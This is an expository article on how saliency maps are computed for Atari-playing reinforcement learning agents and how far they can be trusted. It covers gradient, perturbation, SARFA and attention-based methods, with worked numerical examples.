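# How reliably saliency maps show what Atari-playing agents attend to

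## What would it mean for an Atari agent to attend to something?

A saliency map is a heat map that scores each part of an image by how much it mattered to a neural network's output. Researchers first used such maps to explain image classifiers. From the mid-2010s they also laid them over frames of Atari video games to study agents. Agents here are neural networks that learn to play from screen images by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and training strengthens whatever led to reward. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used the maps to show "what strong agents attend to", and much of the field uses similar language. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims that researchers had drawn from saliency maps of such agents. In all 46, the researchers took the bright areas to be the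 agent's focus. Whether a map can support such a claim depends on what "attend" means for a network and on the network's inputs and outputs.

### The game and the agent's input

The usual test bed is an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) packaged it as a set of standard problems for AI. The screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, the joystick allows 18 actions, and the reward is usually the change in the score from one frame to the next. The console has only 128 bytes of working memory, which hold the game state, such as where the ball is, which bricks still stand, and how many points the player has. A separate chip turns the state into a picture line by line, and the console never stores a finished image (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026, *A Differentiable Atari VCS*).

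The agent's only input is the picture on the screen. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set the pattern with the deep Q-network, or DQN. They turned each frame grey, shrank it, cropped it to a square of 84 by 84 pixels and stacked the last four squares, making the network's input a block of 28,224 brightness values. The stack matters because a single frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving. Other agents, such as those of Greydanus and colleagues, take one small frame at a time and carry information about earlier frames in a recurrent layer, a part of the network whose contents persist from step to step.

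The original console had no source of randomness, so the same actions always produced the same game. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that an agent could score well by memorising a good sequence of actions, without attending to the screen. Their remedy was "sticky actions", where the emulator occasionally ignores the agent's choice and repeats the previous action. The Farama Foundation's *Amidar* page lists a 25% chance of this for the current version of that game.

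### What the network puts out

A DQN outputs one Q-value for each available action. The Q-value estimates the total reward the agent will receive if it takes that action now and then plays as usual. Later rewards count for less, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the next reward and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value.

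An actor-critic agent has an actor, the policy, which gives a probability for each action, and a critic, the value, which gives a single estimate of the discounted reward to come from the current state. In A3C, which Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, one network typically produces both, sharing every layer except the last. The policy's last layer outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each action. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results. A2C is a version of A3C with synchronised updates, and PPO is a later actor-critic method that limits how much each round of training can change the policy.

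A saliency map is always computed for a particular output, so "what the agent attends to" can have two answers for the same frame, one for the policy and one for the value estimate. Greydanus and colleagues mapped both and found that the regions that mattered most to each were generally very different.

### Three games, and why the score is not enough

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks at the top of the screen. Clearing a whole column opens a tunnel, and a ball that gets through it bounces between the ceiling and the top of the wall, quickly knocking out many bricks.

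Pong is a simple version of table tennis in which the agent controls the right-hand paddle and the computer controls the left. Each side tries to get the ball past the other.

Amidar is a game like Pac-Man in which the player has to cover every part of a grid of passages while avoiding enemies. The player earns points for covering new stretches of the grid and extra points for completing a box.

By 2020 a single system had succeeded at 57 Atari games, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), but a high score doesn't show how an agent achieved it. If two features of the screen always change together during training, an agent that uses one will choose the same actions, and get the same score, as an agent that uses the other. The agents will differ only when the features stop changing together. In Pong the computer's paddle follows the ball, so an agent could in principle steer by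 that paddle instead of the ball. After watching Amidar, Tosch, Clary and colleagues concluded in *Toybox* (2019) that the enemies move in fixed loops. If so, the time since the start predicts where the enemies are, and an agent might avoid them by timing alone.

A cue that accompanies the intended cue in training, and that the agent uses instead, is called a shortcut. An agent that relies on a shortcut can fail abruptly when the game changes slightly, and its training score doesn't reveal this risk. This is the main reason to want something like a saliency map. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) still give this reason in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they argue that maps, properly summarised and compared, can expose biases and weaknesses that performance figures miss.

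### Three meanings of "attend"

Suppose someone looks at a saliency map of a Breakout frame and reports that the agent attends to the ball. This could mean that the network's output changes when the ball's pixels change. Many maps measure this kind of sensitivity. Greydanus and colleagues blur a small patch of the frame and record how much the output changes. They interpret the blur as adding uncertainty about position, since a blurred ball could be in any of several places.

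Saying that an agent attends to the ball could also mean that the ball's region gets a large attention weight. Some networks have a layer that computes a weight for each region of the image and uses it to scale the information passed on from that region. Later layers may still make little use of that information.

Most readers, however, will take the report to mean that the agent relies on the ball's position, so that it would act differently if the ball were somewhere else and everything else were the same.

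A numerical example shows the difference between sensitivity and reliance, which are easy to confuse. Breakout has four actions. Suppose their logits are 5, 1, 1 and 1, which gives the first action a probability of about 95%. If blurring one patch lowers the 5 to a 4, that probability falls to about 87%, and the first action is still by far the most likely. If blurring another patch instead raises all four original logits by 2, the policy does not change, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Yet Greydanus and colleagues score a patch by the squared change in the logits, so the second patch would score sixteen times as high as the first.

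A saliency map can also understate how much an agent depends on something. A network with a stack of frames, or with memory, may depend heavily on the ball yet react little when it is blurred in the latest frame, because the earlier frames already indicate where the ball must be. The same can happen with two redundant cues, because when either one is erased, the other is enough. Beylier and colleagues accept that their attention profiles, which add up saliency object by object, cannot on their own establish that the policy uses an object, so they pair the profiles with tests of behaviour.

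### Changing the pixels and changing the game

Testing for reliance requires a different experiment from the one behind a typical saliency map. Atrey and colleagues show the difference with a causal diagram in which the game state determines the pixels, the network turns the pixels into logits, the logits determine the action, and the action feeds into the next game state. A perturbation, such as a blur or a black patch, changes the pixels but leaves the game state as it was. In a game-state intervention, the researcher changes a variable inside the game, and the game draws the resulting screen.

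Take the ball in Breakout again. A researcher who blacks it out in one frame has made a picture of a game in progress with no ball, while inside the emulator the ball flies on and reappears in the next frame. The network has probably never met such a picture in training, and Atrey and colleagues warn that its output may not be well defined there. A large reaction could reflect the strangeness of the image as much as the importance of the ball. A researcher who instead moves the ball inside the game gets a screen that the game can draw, and can let play continue to see whether the paddle goes to the new place. (For a few steps the stack will still contain frames with the ball in its old position, so even this change is not perfectly clean.)

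Moving things inside the game can also change too much. Atrey and colleagues distinguish interventions that alter the state but preserve the concept under study, such as reflecting the whole scene, from "fat-hand" interventions, which disturb other relevant things. The term comes from the literature on causation. Researchers also need to know something about the game's rules. If Amidar's enemies follow a stored list of positions, as Tosch and colleagues suspected, an enemy that a researcher moves will jump back to the next position on the list.

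The standard environment could save and restore a game, but it gave researchers no practical way to edit the saved state as they wished and resume play from it. Tosch and colleagues wrote Toybox to let researchers pause, edit and resume games. It contains imitations of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders, because Atari's source code is not available. Tosch and colleagues compared the imitations with the originals mainly by checking whether agents reached similar scores and rankings in both, which they largely did for Breakout and Amidar.

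### From a bright patch to an explanation

Researchers usually go from a bright patch on a saliency map to claims about what the agent has learned and what it is trying to do. Atrey and colleagues propose a standard form for such claims, in which some concept is salient, therefore the agent has learned some representation, which results in some behaviour. In the best-known example, tunnelling, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and as a result it moves the paddle to send the ball there.

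The argument assumes that the map shows the network's real sensitivity to the highlighted pixels, that this sensitivity reflects a learned concept, and that the concept influences the agent's behaviour. Any one of these assumptions can be false while the other two are true.

The link from map to sensitivity concerns fidelity, which is how well a map matches what influences the output. Critics have suspected that some saliency methods pick out edges whatever the network has learned. Such a method could highlight an unfinished tunnel just because it is a dark gap between bright bricks, with sharp edges on both sides. Different methods can also give different maps of the same frame, and there is no known correct map to check them against. Maier and colleagues have rebuilt the console in software that exactly reproduces the memory and screens of 64 games, so the path from game state to picture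 is now completely known. But nobody has an independent account of how the trained weights turn the picture into an action.

Even if the map is faithful and the output does depend on the pixels in the gap, the network may have no concept of a tunnel. The same pixels could also correspond to a hole at that particular spot, a low count of remaining bricks, or a late stage of the game. If the network had learned a general concept of a tunnel, a tunnel elsewhere in the wall should affect the output in a similar way, but in the agent that Atrey and colleagues tested, moving the tunnel changed the saliency.

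Even a network that recognises tunnels need not choose its actions to create them. In the tunnelling episode that Greydanus and colleagues describe, it was the value map that lit up at the far left of the wall and stayed lit for about 70 frames. Because a value estimate is a forecast, a critic that has learned that points tend to follow an open tunnel will respond to one whether or not the actor helps to create it.

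Tosch and colleagues tested this last link directly in Toybox with an agent trained by PPO. For each brick, they removed all the other bricks in its column, leaving a tunnel one hit short of completion, and measured how long the agent took to knock out the last brick. An agent able to build tunnels should do this about equally well on the left and right of the board. The agent cleared one central column very quickly, the column next to it and some bricks at the upper left somewhat more slowly, and the rest all in about the same time. It also tended to send the ball to the same places regardless of how the bricks were arranged.

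This result comes from a single agent, and the well-known tunnelling claims are about other agents, trained by DQN and A3C. Slow times might also be due to poor aim. Still, the result suggests that tunnels can appear without a plan, because an agent that keeps returning the ball along the same few paths will eventually make a hole in the wall.

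## How is a saliency map computed from a trained agent?

Every method in this section starts from a trained agent whose weights are fixed. A researcher picks one frame and one output of the network, such as the Q-value of the chosen action, and computes a score for each pixel or region of the frame. Saulières (2026) classifies such explanations as post hoc in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* because they come after training. Attention layers are a separate case because designers build them into the network before training. The methods date from 2013 to 2020 but are still in use. Beylier and colleagues based their 2025 study of Atari agents on methods from this period.

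*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) sorts saliency methods into three groups. Gradient methods compute how much the output would change if a pixel changed very slightly. Propagation methods pass the output backwards through the network and divide it among the pixels. Perturbation methods alter part of the frame, run the network again and compare the outputs. Perturbation methods work on any agent because they need only the network's inputs and outputs, whereas the other two need access to its internals.

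### Working backwards from the output

A network's output is a function of its input pixels, so it has a derivative with respect to each of them. The Jacobian is the full set of these derivatives. Near a particular frame s₀, the Q-value of an action is roughly a linear function of the pixels:

Q(s, a) ≈ w · s + b, where w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at s₀

Each pixel's entry in w is its saliency. If the entry is 4, for example, raising the pixel's brightness by 0.01 raises the Q-value by about 0.04. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes how each weight affects the error during training, can also compute how each pixel affects the Q-value. This takes little computation, because a single backward pass covers all 28,224 input values of a DQN.

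Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made maps of this kind for Atari agents, following a method that Simonyan and colleagues had proposed for image classifiers in 2013. Their network splits into two streams near the end. One stream estimates V(s), the value of the current state. The other estimates the advantage of each action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better the action is than what the agent would get on average by following its policy. They computed a separate map for each stream:

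value map: |∂V(s)/∂s|

advantage map: |∂A(s, a\*)/∂s|, where a\* is the action with the highest advantage

The vertical bars take the absolute value of the derivative, so the map doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the output. Wang and colleagues displayed the map in the red channel of a colour picture and the grey frame in the green and blue channels, which makes the sensitive pixels look red. In the racing game Enduro, the value map was bright on the score and on the road, particularly at the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was mostly dark until a car was immediately ahead.

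In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) computed Jacobian maps for DQNs and put them in an interactive viewer. The viewer plots game states as points, and clicking a point shows the frame with its map.

A derivative is limited because it describes only very small changes. Suppose an output rises with a pixel's brightness until the brightness reaches 0.5, then stays flat. If the pixel is at 0.9, the derivative is zero, even though blacking out the pixel would lower the output a lot. Another objection, from Greydanus and colleagues, is that the change to the image that would raise the output fastest need not have any physical meaning in the game, and following it tends to lead away from realistic frames. They found Jacobian maps of Atari agents generally poor, so they looked for another method. SmoothGrad, a refinement of the gradient that Beylier and colleagues used as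 a cross-check, averages the derivatives over several noisy copies of the same image.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the output instead of measuring its slope. Working backward from the output, it gives each neuron a share, called its "relevance", and divides that share among the neurons that feed into it, until the shares reach the pixels. In the simplest version, the shares are proportional to the contributions, so if one neuron adds 3 to a Q-value of 5 and another adds 2, they receive 3 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output. Beylier and colleagues made LRP their main method because its maps are usually sharper than gradient maps and it needs less computation than perturbation. They first find the neurons in the last hidden layer that together hold 90% of the relevance, then make a pixel map for each one. To score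 an object such as the ball, they add up the relevance of its pixels in each map, weight each sum by the neuron's relevance, and average the totals over 50 frames.

### Covering and blurring parts of the frame

Occlusion is the simplest perturbation method. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded how the output of an image classifier changed with the position of the square. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the classifier's top answer became "tennis ball". For an Atari agent, every pixel in the covered patch gets the score

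S = q(I) − q(I′)

where I is the original frame, I′ is the frame with the patch covered, and q is the Q-value of the action that the agent chose in the original frame. Huber and colleagues write the score as 1 − q(I′). This gives the same map after rescaling, because the two versions differ by the same constant at every pixel.

Greydanus and colleagues object to grey squares because they add something to the image, namely a colour and four sharp edges. They wanted a perturbation that takes information away without putting any in. Their method begins by computing a blurred copy A(I) of the whole frame, in which each pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights follow a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The method then blends the blurred copy into the original around one location (i, j):

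Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A(I) ⊙ M

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two images pixel by pixel. The mask M is a smooth bump centred on (i, j), with a variance of 25 (a standard deviation of 5 pixels). If the bump has a height of 1, the pixel at the centre comes entirely from the blurred copy, a pixel 5 away is 61% blurred copy and 39% original, and a pixel 10 away is 14% blurred copy.

The network then processes the same sequence of frames as before, except that the blur replaces part of the latest one. Greydanus and colleagues score the location separately for the policy and for the value estimate:

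S_policy = ½ ‖z − z′‖²

S_value = ½ (V − V′)²

Here z is the list of logits for the original frame and z′ is the list for the blurred one. The expression ‖z − z′‖² is the sum, over all actions, of the squared differences between them. Greydanus and colleagues used logits instead of the final probabilities because logits gave sharper maps. The effects of this choice appear in the example below. Because the differences are squared, a patch that favours the chosen action and a patch that counts against it can get the same score.

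These agents' frames are 80 by 80 pixels, so scoring every pixel would take 6,400 extra runs of the network per map. Greydanus and colleagues instead score one location in every 5-by-5 patch, which takes 256 runs, and enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the frame. Each blur is wider than the grid spacing, so neighbouring blurs overlap, and even a ball a pixel or two across will appear as a blob. The researchers usually show the policy map in blue and the value map in red.

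Blurring the latest frame doesn't change what the recurrent layer has stored from earlier frames. Greydanus and colleagues measured the influence of this memory by shrinking the stored values by 1% and recording how much the policy changed. This gives one number for each moment of the game rather than a map, because the stored values have no position on the screen.

### Removing objects

In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) scored whole objects, which they thought people would find easier to understand than a grid of patches that ignores object boundaries. The companion paper by Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes how they found the objects. They made small template pictures of each game's objects by hand. A program then slid each template over the frame and computed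 how well the two matched at every position. Li and colleagues measured the match with a normalised correlation, which subtracts the average brightness first. It therefore copes better with changes in intensity than the simplest measure, the sum of the squared differences in brightness between the template and the patch beneath it.

The program then paints over one object at a time in the background colour, and the object's saliency is the resulting drop in the Q-value:

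w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a)

where s_o is the frame without the object. A positive w means that the Q-value is higher with the object present, and Iyer and colleagues speak of a "good" object. A negative w marks a "bad" one. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet within reach should get a positive score and a ghost close by a negative one, which is information that the squared scores of the blur method lose.

A saliency map for k objects takes k + 1 runs of the network, not the 2k that Iyer and colleagues give, because the Q-value of the original frame is the same for every object. The method takes so few runs because it tests only objects, and someone has to decide in advance what counts as one. A feature without a template cannot appear on the map, however much the network depends on it.

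### Random combinations

Removing things one at a time also misses redundant cues. RISE and LIME avoid this problem by hiding many regions at once in random combinations.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, generate each mask from a coarse grid. Each cell of the grid is 1 (visible) with probability p and 0 (hidden) otherwise. They enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the image, shift it by a random number of pixels, and multiply the image by it. (Hiding pixels independently would allow far too many combinations to sample well, and scattered changes to single pixels can cause large swings in the output.) After N masks, the score of pixel λ is

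S(λ) = 1/(N · E[M]) × Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

where f is the output and E[M] is the average value of a mask. Apart from the smoothing, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows, this is simply the average output over the masks that leave the pixel visible. Suppose an output is 3 when at least one of two cues is visible and 1 when neither is. Covering either cue alone changes nothing, so occlusion scores both at zero. In RISE with p = ½, each cue scores 3, and a pixel that makes no difference scores 2.5. RISE therefore detects both cues, but only the differences between its scores mean anything, since irrelevant pixels don't score zero.

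LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, starts by dividing the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It greys out random subsets of them and records the output f(z) for each altered image z. It then fits a linear model g(z′) = w · z′, where z′ is a list of ones and zeros for the superpixels that are present and absent. The fit minimises

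Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

where the weight π(z) is larger for images closer to the original. A preliminary step selects a limited number of superpixels so that the explanation stays short. The fitted weights w are the saliency scores. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that no linear model may fit well if the network is strongly non-linear even close to the original image. They also point out that some behaviour has nothing to do with which patches are present, such as a classifier that labels any sepia-toned photograph "retro". The position of a ball raises a similar difficulty, because greying out the ball tests only for its presence. The result also depends on how the image is cut up. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) calls this step crucial, and in Breakout a division that lumped the ball together with the background would leave the ball without a score of its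 own.

### Scoring the chosen action: SARFA

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) argue that a large change in the output is not enough to explain why an agent chose a particular action. They illustrate this with a chess position in which the program Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. Removing White's queen lowers the value of every move, so the drop in Q-value makes that queen look important, though it plays no part in the trap. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive without changing the value of the chosen move. The blur method's formula counts changes in the outputs for all actions, so it marks the pawn as important too.

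Puri and colleagues derive two requirements from this. Specificity means a feature should score highly only if removing it hurts the chosen action more than the others. Relevance means a feature should score low if removing it mainly changes how the other actions compare with one another. Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), combines the two to score any kind of perturbation. On Atari frames, they used the blur.

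For specificity, SARFA applies the softmax function to the Q-values and measures how much the share of the chosen action â falls when s, the original input, becomes s′, the perturbed one:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

For relevance, it leaves out the chosen action and applies softmax to the rest, which gives a set of shares R(s, a) that add up to 1. It then compares these shares before and after the perturbation by means of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

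D = Σ R(s′, a) · ln[R(s′, a) / R(s, a)], summed over all actions except â

D is zero if the other actions keep the same shares and has no upper limit. SARFA turns it into a measure of similarity between 0 and 1, and the final score is the harmonic mean of that similarity and Δp:

K = 1/(1 + D)

S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp)

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of two numbers, so a feature needs both a fall in the chosen action's share and little disturbance among the rest. If a perturbation makes the chosen action more likely, Δp is negative and the formula no longer has a sensible meaning. Anyone implementing SARFA should take K from Puri and colleagues. The appendix of Huber and colleagues prints it as the divergence itself, which would reward disturbance among the other actions instead of penalising it. (SARFA did well in parts of their benchmark, so this is probably a slip in the text and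 not in their code.)

### One example, three answers

Suppose an agent has three actions with scores of 2, 1 and 0. These could be logits or Q-values, and the agent prefers the action with a score of 2. Blurring the points display at the top of the screen lowers all three scores by 1. Blurring the ball lowers only the score of the preferred action, which brings it level with the next best. The three formulas give these results:

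| What the blur covers | New scores | Half the squared change | Drop in the chosen action's score | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points display | 1, 0, −1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Ball | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.39 |

The formula of Greydanus and colleagues halves the sum of the squared changes. The points display has three squared changes of 1, which gives 1.5, and the ball has one, which gives 0.5. The formula of Iyer and colleagues uses only the score of the preferred action, which falls from 2 to 1 in both cases.

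SARFA starts from the softmax shares. The preferred action's share is 66.5% in the original frame and doesn't change when the blur covers the points display, so Δp and the score are both 0. When the blur covers the ball, the share falls to 42.2%, so Δp is 0.243. The other two actions keep their scores of 1 and 0, so D is 0 and K is 1. The score is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is 2 × 0.243/1.243, or about 0.39.

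The order reverses because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, as in the earlier Breakout example. Subtracting a constant c from every score multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(−c), which cancels. If an agent chooses by these scores, blurring the points display doesn't change its actions, but blurring the ball leaves no single action with the highest score.

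The blur method would also have ranked the ball first if it had used probabilities instead of logits. Its formula would then give about 0.05 for the ball and 0 for the points display. The choice between logits and probabilities can therefore determine which object looks more important. Greydanus and colleagues made that choice because of how the maps looked, and they mention it in a footnote.

Differences of this kind are probably common in agents that output Q-values, because the part that all actions share can be very large. Wang and colleagues report that for an agent trained on the submarine game Seaquest, the average value of a state was about 15, while the gap between the best and second-best action was about 0.04. Lowering every Q-value by 1 would not change this agent's choice, but lowering only the best one by 0.05 usually would, even though that drop is one-twentieth the size.

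Whether a saliency map should highlight the score depends on what someone wants to explain. Huber and colleagues found that none of the SARFA maps they looked at highlighted the score, while every other method they tested regularly did. Those highlights aren't necessarily mistakes, because the score is a good indication of how the game is going, and a network that estimates future reward may well use it. A SARFA map is the better guide to why the agent moved left rather than right, but it is close to useless for finding out what the value estimate depends on.

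SARFA uses a softmax, which is sensitive to the scale of the rewards. When Q-values are as close together as those in Seaquest, the softmax gives the two best actions almost equal probabilities, 51% and 49% if there are only two actions. Lowering the better action's Q-value by 0.05 then reverses the agent's choice but gives a SARFA score of only about 0.025. This may not matter within one map, since researchers usually rescale the colours, but it makes scores from different games hard to compare.

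The relevance part of the formula can also have less effect than expected. Suppose a perturbation raises only the second action's score, as removing the black pawn did in the chess example, and raises it from 1 to 2. The preferred action's share falls by 0.197 and K is still 0.94, so the SARFA score is about 0.33, not far below the ball's 0.39. With more actions, the divergence can be larger and the penalty heavier. On chess positions, though, Puri and colleagues found that the combined score agreed better with experts than either part did alone.

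### Choices behind a finished map

A published map is usually a frame with coloured patches, which doesn't show the many decisions behind it. One is what to replace the removed pixels with. Huber and colleagues use black because most Atari games have a near-black background. In Breakout this works for the ball, but a black patch over the wall looks like a gap where the agent has already knocked out some bricks, and the network may react to the apparent gap. A grey patch over an empty part of the screen adds an object that wasn't there.

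Blurring avoids hard edges, but it leaves a uniform area unchanged, because averaging identical pixels gives the same pixel. Empty background far from any object will therefore score zero, whatever the network has learned. An agent in Amidar might depend heavily on there being no enemy in the next passage, and a saliency map made by blurring could not show it. Petsiuk and colleagues mention that blurring may also remove too little, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings and the traces that remain.

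Sometimes nobody deliberately chooses what replaces the hidden pixels. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that multiplying a preprocessed image by a mask sets the hidden pixels to zero, and what zero represents depends on the preprocessing. In the frames of Greydanus and colleagues, brightness runs from 0 to 1, so zeroed pixels are black. Zeiler and Fergus's classifier subtracts the average training image during preprocessing, so zeroed pixels take their values from that average image.

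The choice of output can matter more than the choice of formula. A DQN's Q-value for the chosen action, the obvious output to use, mixes the value of the state with the advantage of the action, and Huber and colleagues recommend keeping the two apart. In the three-action example, if the average of the three scores is taken as the value of the state, the preferred action has an advantage of 1. This advantage stays at 1 when the blur covers the points display and falls to 0.33 when it covers the ball. Measuring saliency as the drop in advantage therefore gives 0 for the points display and 0.67 for the ball, which is the same order as SARFA gives, with a simpler formula.

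Patch size affects what a map can show. If a patch is smaller than the paddle, the network may still be able to locate the paddle from the part left visible, so the score may come out low. A patch big enough to cover both the ball and the paddle cannot show which of them mattered. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide on photographs and chose 35 by appearance, as a good compromise between sharp and smooth maps. Huber and colleagues warn that researchers often adjust such settings by hand until the maps seem reasonable, which does not guarantee that the maps match what the network is doing. They instead compared 4,918 combinations of settings using a numerical test of fidelity.

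Finally, a perturbed image can mislead the network. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022) notes that a grey square on the background of a handwritten digit might look like a 0 or like part of an 8 or 9. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas could pass for a balloon. An Atari agent that takes a stack of frames as input may also receive frames that contradict each other. If a researcher covers the ball only in the latest of four frames, the ball moves normally through three of them and then vanishes. Covering it in all four removes the contradiction, but a game without a ball is still unfamiliar to the network. How unfamiliar the frames are depends on which object is covered. Painting over a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man produces a frame that could easily occur in play, because Ms. Pac-Man eats pellets, but painting over Ms.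 Pac-Man herself produces one that the agent has probably never had to act on.

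## Are maps from built-in attention layers more trustworthy?

A perturbation map shows how a network responds to altered frames, some of which look unlike any it was trained on. Some researchers avoid this problem by building an attention layer into the agent before training. They can then record the layer's weights during normal play and draw them over the unaltered frames.

### From weights to a picture

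*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that uses queries to get information from the screen. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the image, and a recurrent layer turn each frame of 210 by 160 pixels into a grid of 27 by 20 locations. Each location has a key, which affects how much weight the location receives, and contents, which hold the information it can pass on. (The paper calls the contents "values", a word that has another meaning for agents.) Keys and contents both include 64 numbers that encode the location's position.

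The agent forms four queries from its memory of earlier steps, before it has processed the new frame. Each query q is a list of numbers as long as a key, and the layer uses it in three steps:

score: eᵢ = q · kᵢ

weight: αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

answer: a = Σᵢ αᵢcᵢ

Here kᵢ and cᵢ are the key and contents of location i. The product q · kᵢ multiplies each number in the query by the matching number in the key and adds up the results. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If there were only three locations, with scores of 4, 1 and 1, their weights would be about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The answer is the weighted sum of the contents. Everything the agent learns from the current frame must pass through its four answers, which hold 736 numbers in total, compared with 99,360 in the contents of the whole grid.

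Each query produces its own map. Mott and colleagues enlarge the grid of weights to the size of the frame and lay it on top, so regions with high weights look bright and the rest look dark.

In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) made a smaller change to the standard DQN network, which they trained with PPO. Their added layer uses no queries and computes a score x for each location from the image alone, then turns it into a positive weight with the function ln(1 + eˣ). The weights don't have to add up to 1. In the main version, Sparse FLS, the network multiplies each location's features by its weight and passes them all on in their original positions, rather than summing them. To draw the map, they light up the whole patch of the frame that feeds each location, with a brightness proportional to the weight. A second version, Dense FLS,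 uses smaller patches to get sharper maps, but it has so many locations that the network must sum their features to fit in memory.

### What attention does to the score

Mott and colleagues trained their agent on 57 games. Its median score was 407.1% of a human player's, compared with 284.5% for a network with neither attention nor a recurrent layer and 45.0% for a similar network with a recurrent layer. The means were 1,649%, 1,479.5% and 1,222%. Results varied widely between games. The attention agent scored far higher than the first of these networks in Amidar (1,138.9% against 50.9%), the same in Pong and lower in Breakout (2,284.2% against 2,963.5%).

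Nikulin and colleagues trained five agents of each design on six games. These are the average scores:

| Game | No attention | Sparse FLS | Dense FLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 866 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 532 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 2,114 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,977 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,368 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,549 |

Sparse FLS did about as well as the standard network or better, although its Space Invaders scores varied so much that the average means little. Dense FLS, which gives the sharper pictures, usually did worse. Nikulin and colleagues suspect that adding up the locations discards information about where things are, such as the ball and paddle in Breakout. When they added the same step to Sparse FLS, its score fell in all six games. Mott and colleagues include position numbers in the contents to prevent this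 loss.

### The case for attention maps

The main argument for these maps is that the weights are part of the agent's computation. In Mott and colleagues' agent, for example, a location with a weight of zero adds nothing to the answer. A perturbation map, by contrast, is estimated afterwards and depends on the choice of patch size, filling and formula. In *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019) call their own maps "rationalizations"; they computed them from gradients after training.

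Unlike blur maps, attention maps can also show that an agent is checking an empty place. In Ms. Pac-Man, Mott and colleagues saw the attention weights extend along the passages ahead of the player, as if the agent were checking them for ghosts.

In one of several tests of their maps, they took four games, set every attention weight below a tenth of the largest to zero, and let the agent play on. Its score was 88% of the original in Breakout, 89% in Ms. Pac-Man, 98% in Space Invaders and 116% in Seaquest, with uncertainties of 11 to 29 percentage points. The agent therefore seems to need little information from the locations that look dark on the maps.

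Mott and colleagues also painted an extra fish into the frames of Seaquest, at a time and place where none appeared in training. The attention weights moved to the fish, and the submarine approached it and fired. Since the fish existed only in the pixels, the shot had no effect, and the submarine turned back and fired again. This is good evidence that the agent responds to fish and has not just memorised a routine. It is weaker evidence that the attention map is trustworthy, because an agent without an attention layer might also have approached the fish and fired, and they don't report testing one.

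Finally, they made blur maps of the same agent. In their Ms. Pac-Man example, the blur map for the policy matched the weights of one query, and the blur map for the value estimate matched those of another. They give no figure for the agreement. Still, Saulières found that only 55 of 238 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents compare their explanations with those of another method.

### What a bright region leaves out

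Each location on the grid contains information from a much larger area than the map shows. Given the filter sizes in Mott and colleagues' agent, each location takes in a patch of 36 by 36 pixels from the current frame, but neighbouring locations are only 8 pixels apart. The map therefore shows only about a twentieth of the area that each location covers. The recurrent layer also passes information between neighbouring locations at every step. After 25 steps, or less than two seconds of play, a location can in principle contain information from anywhere on the screen.

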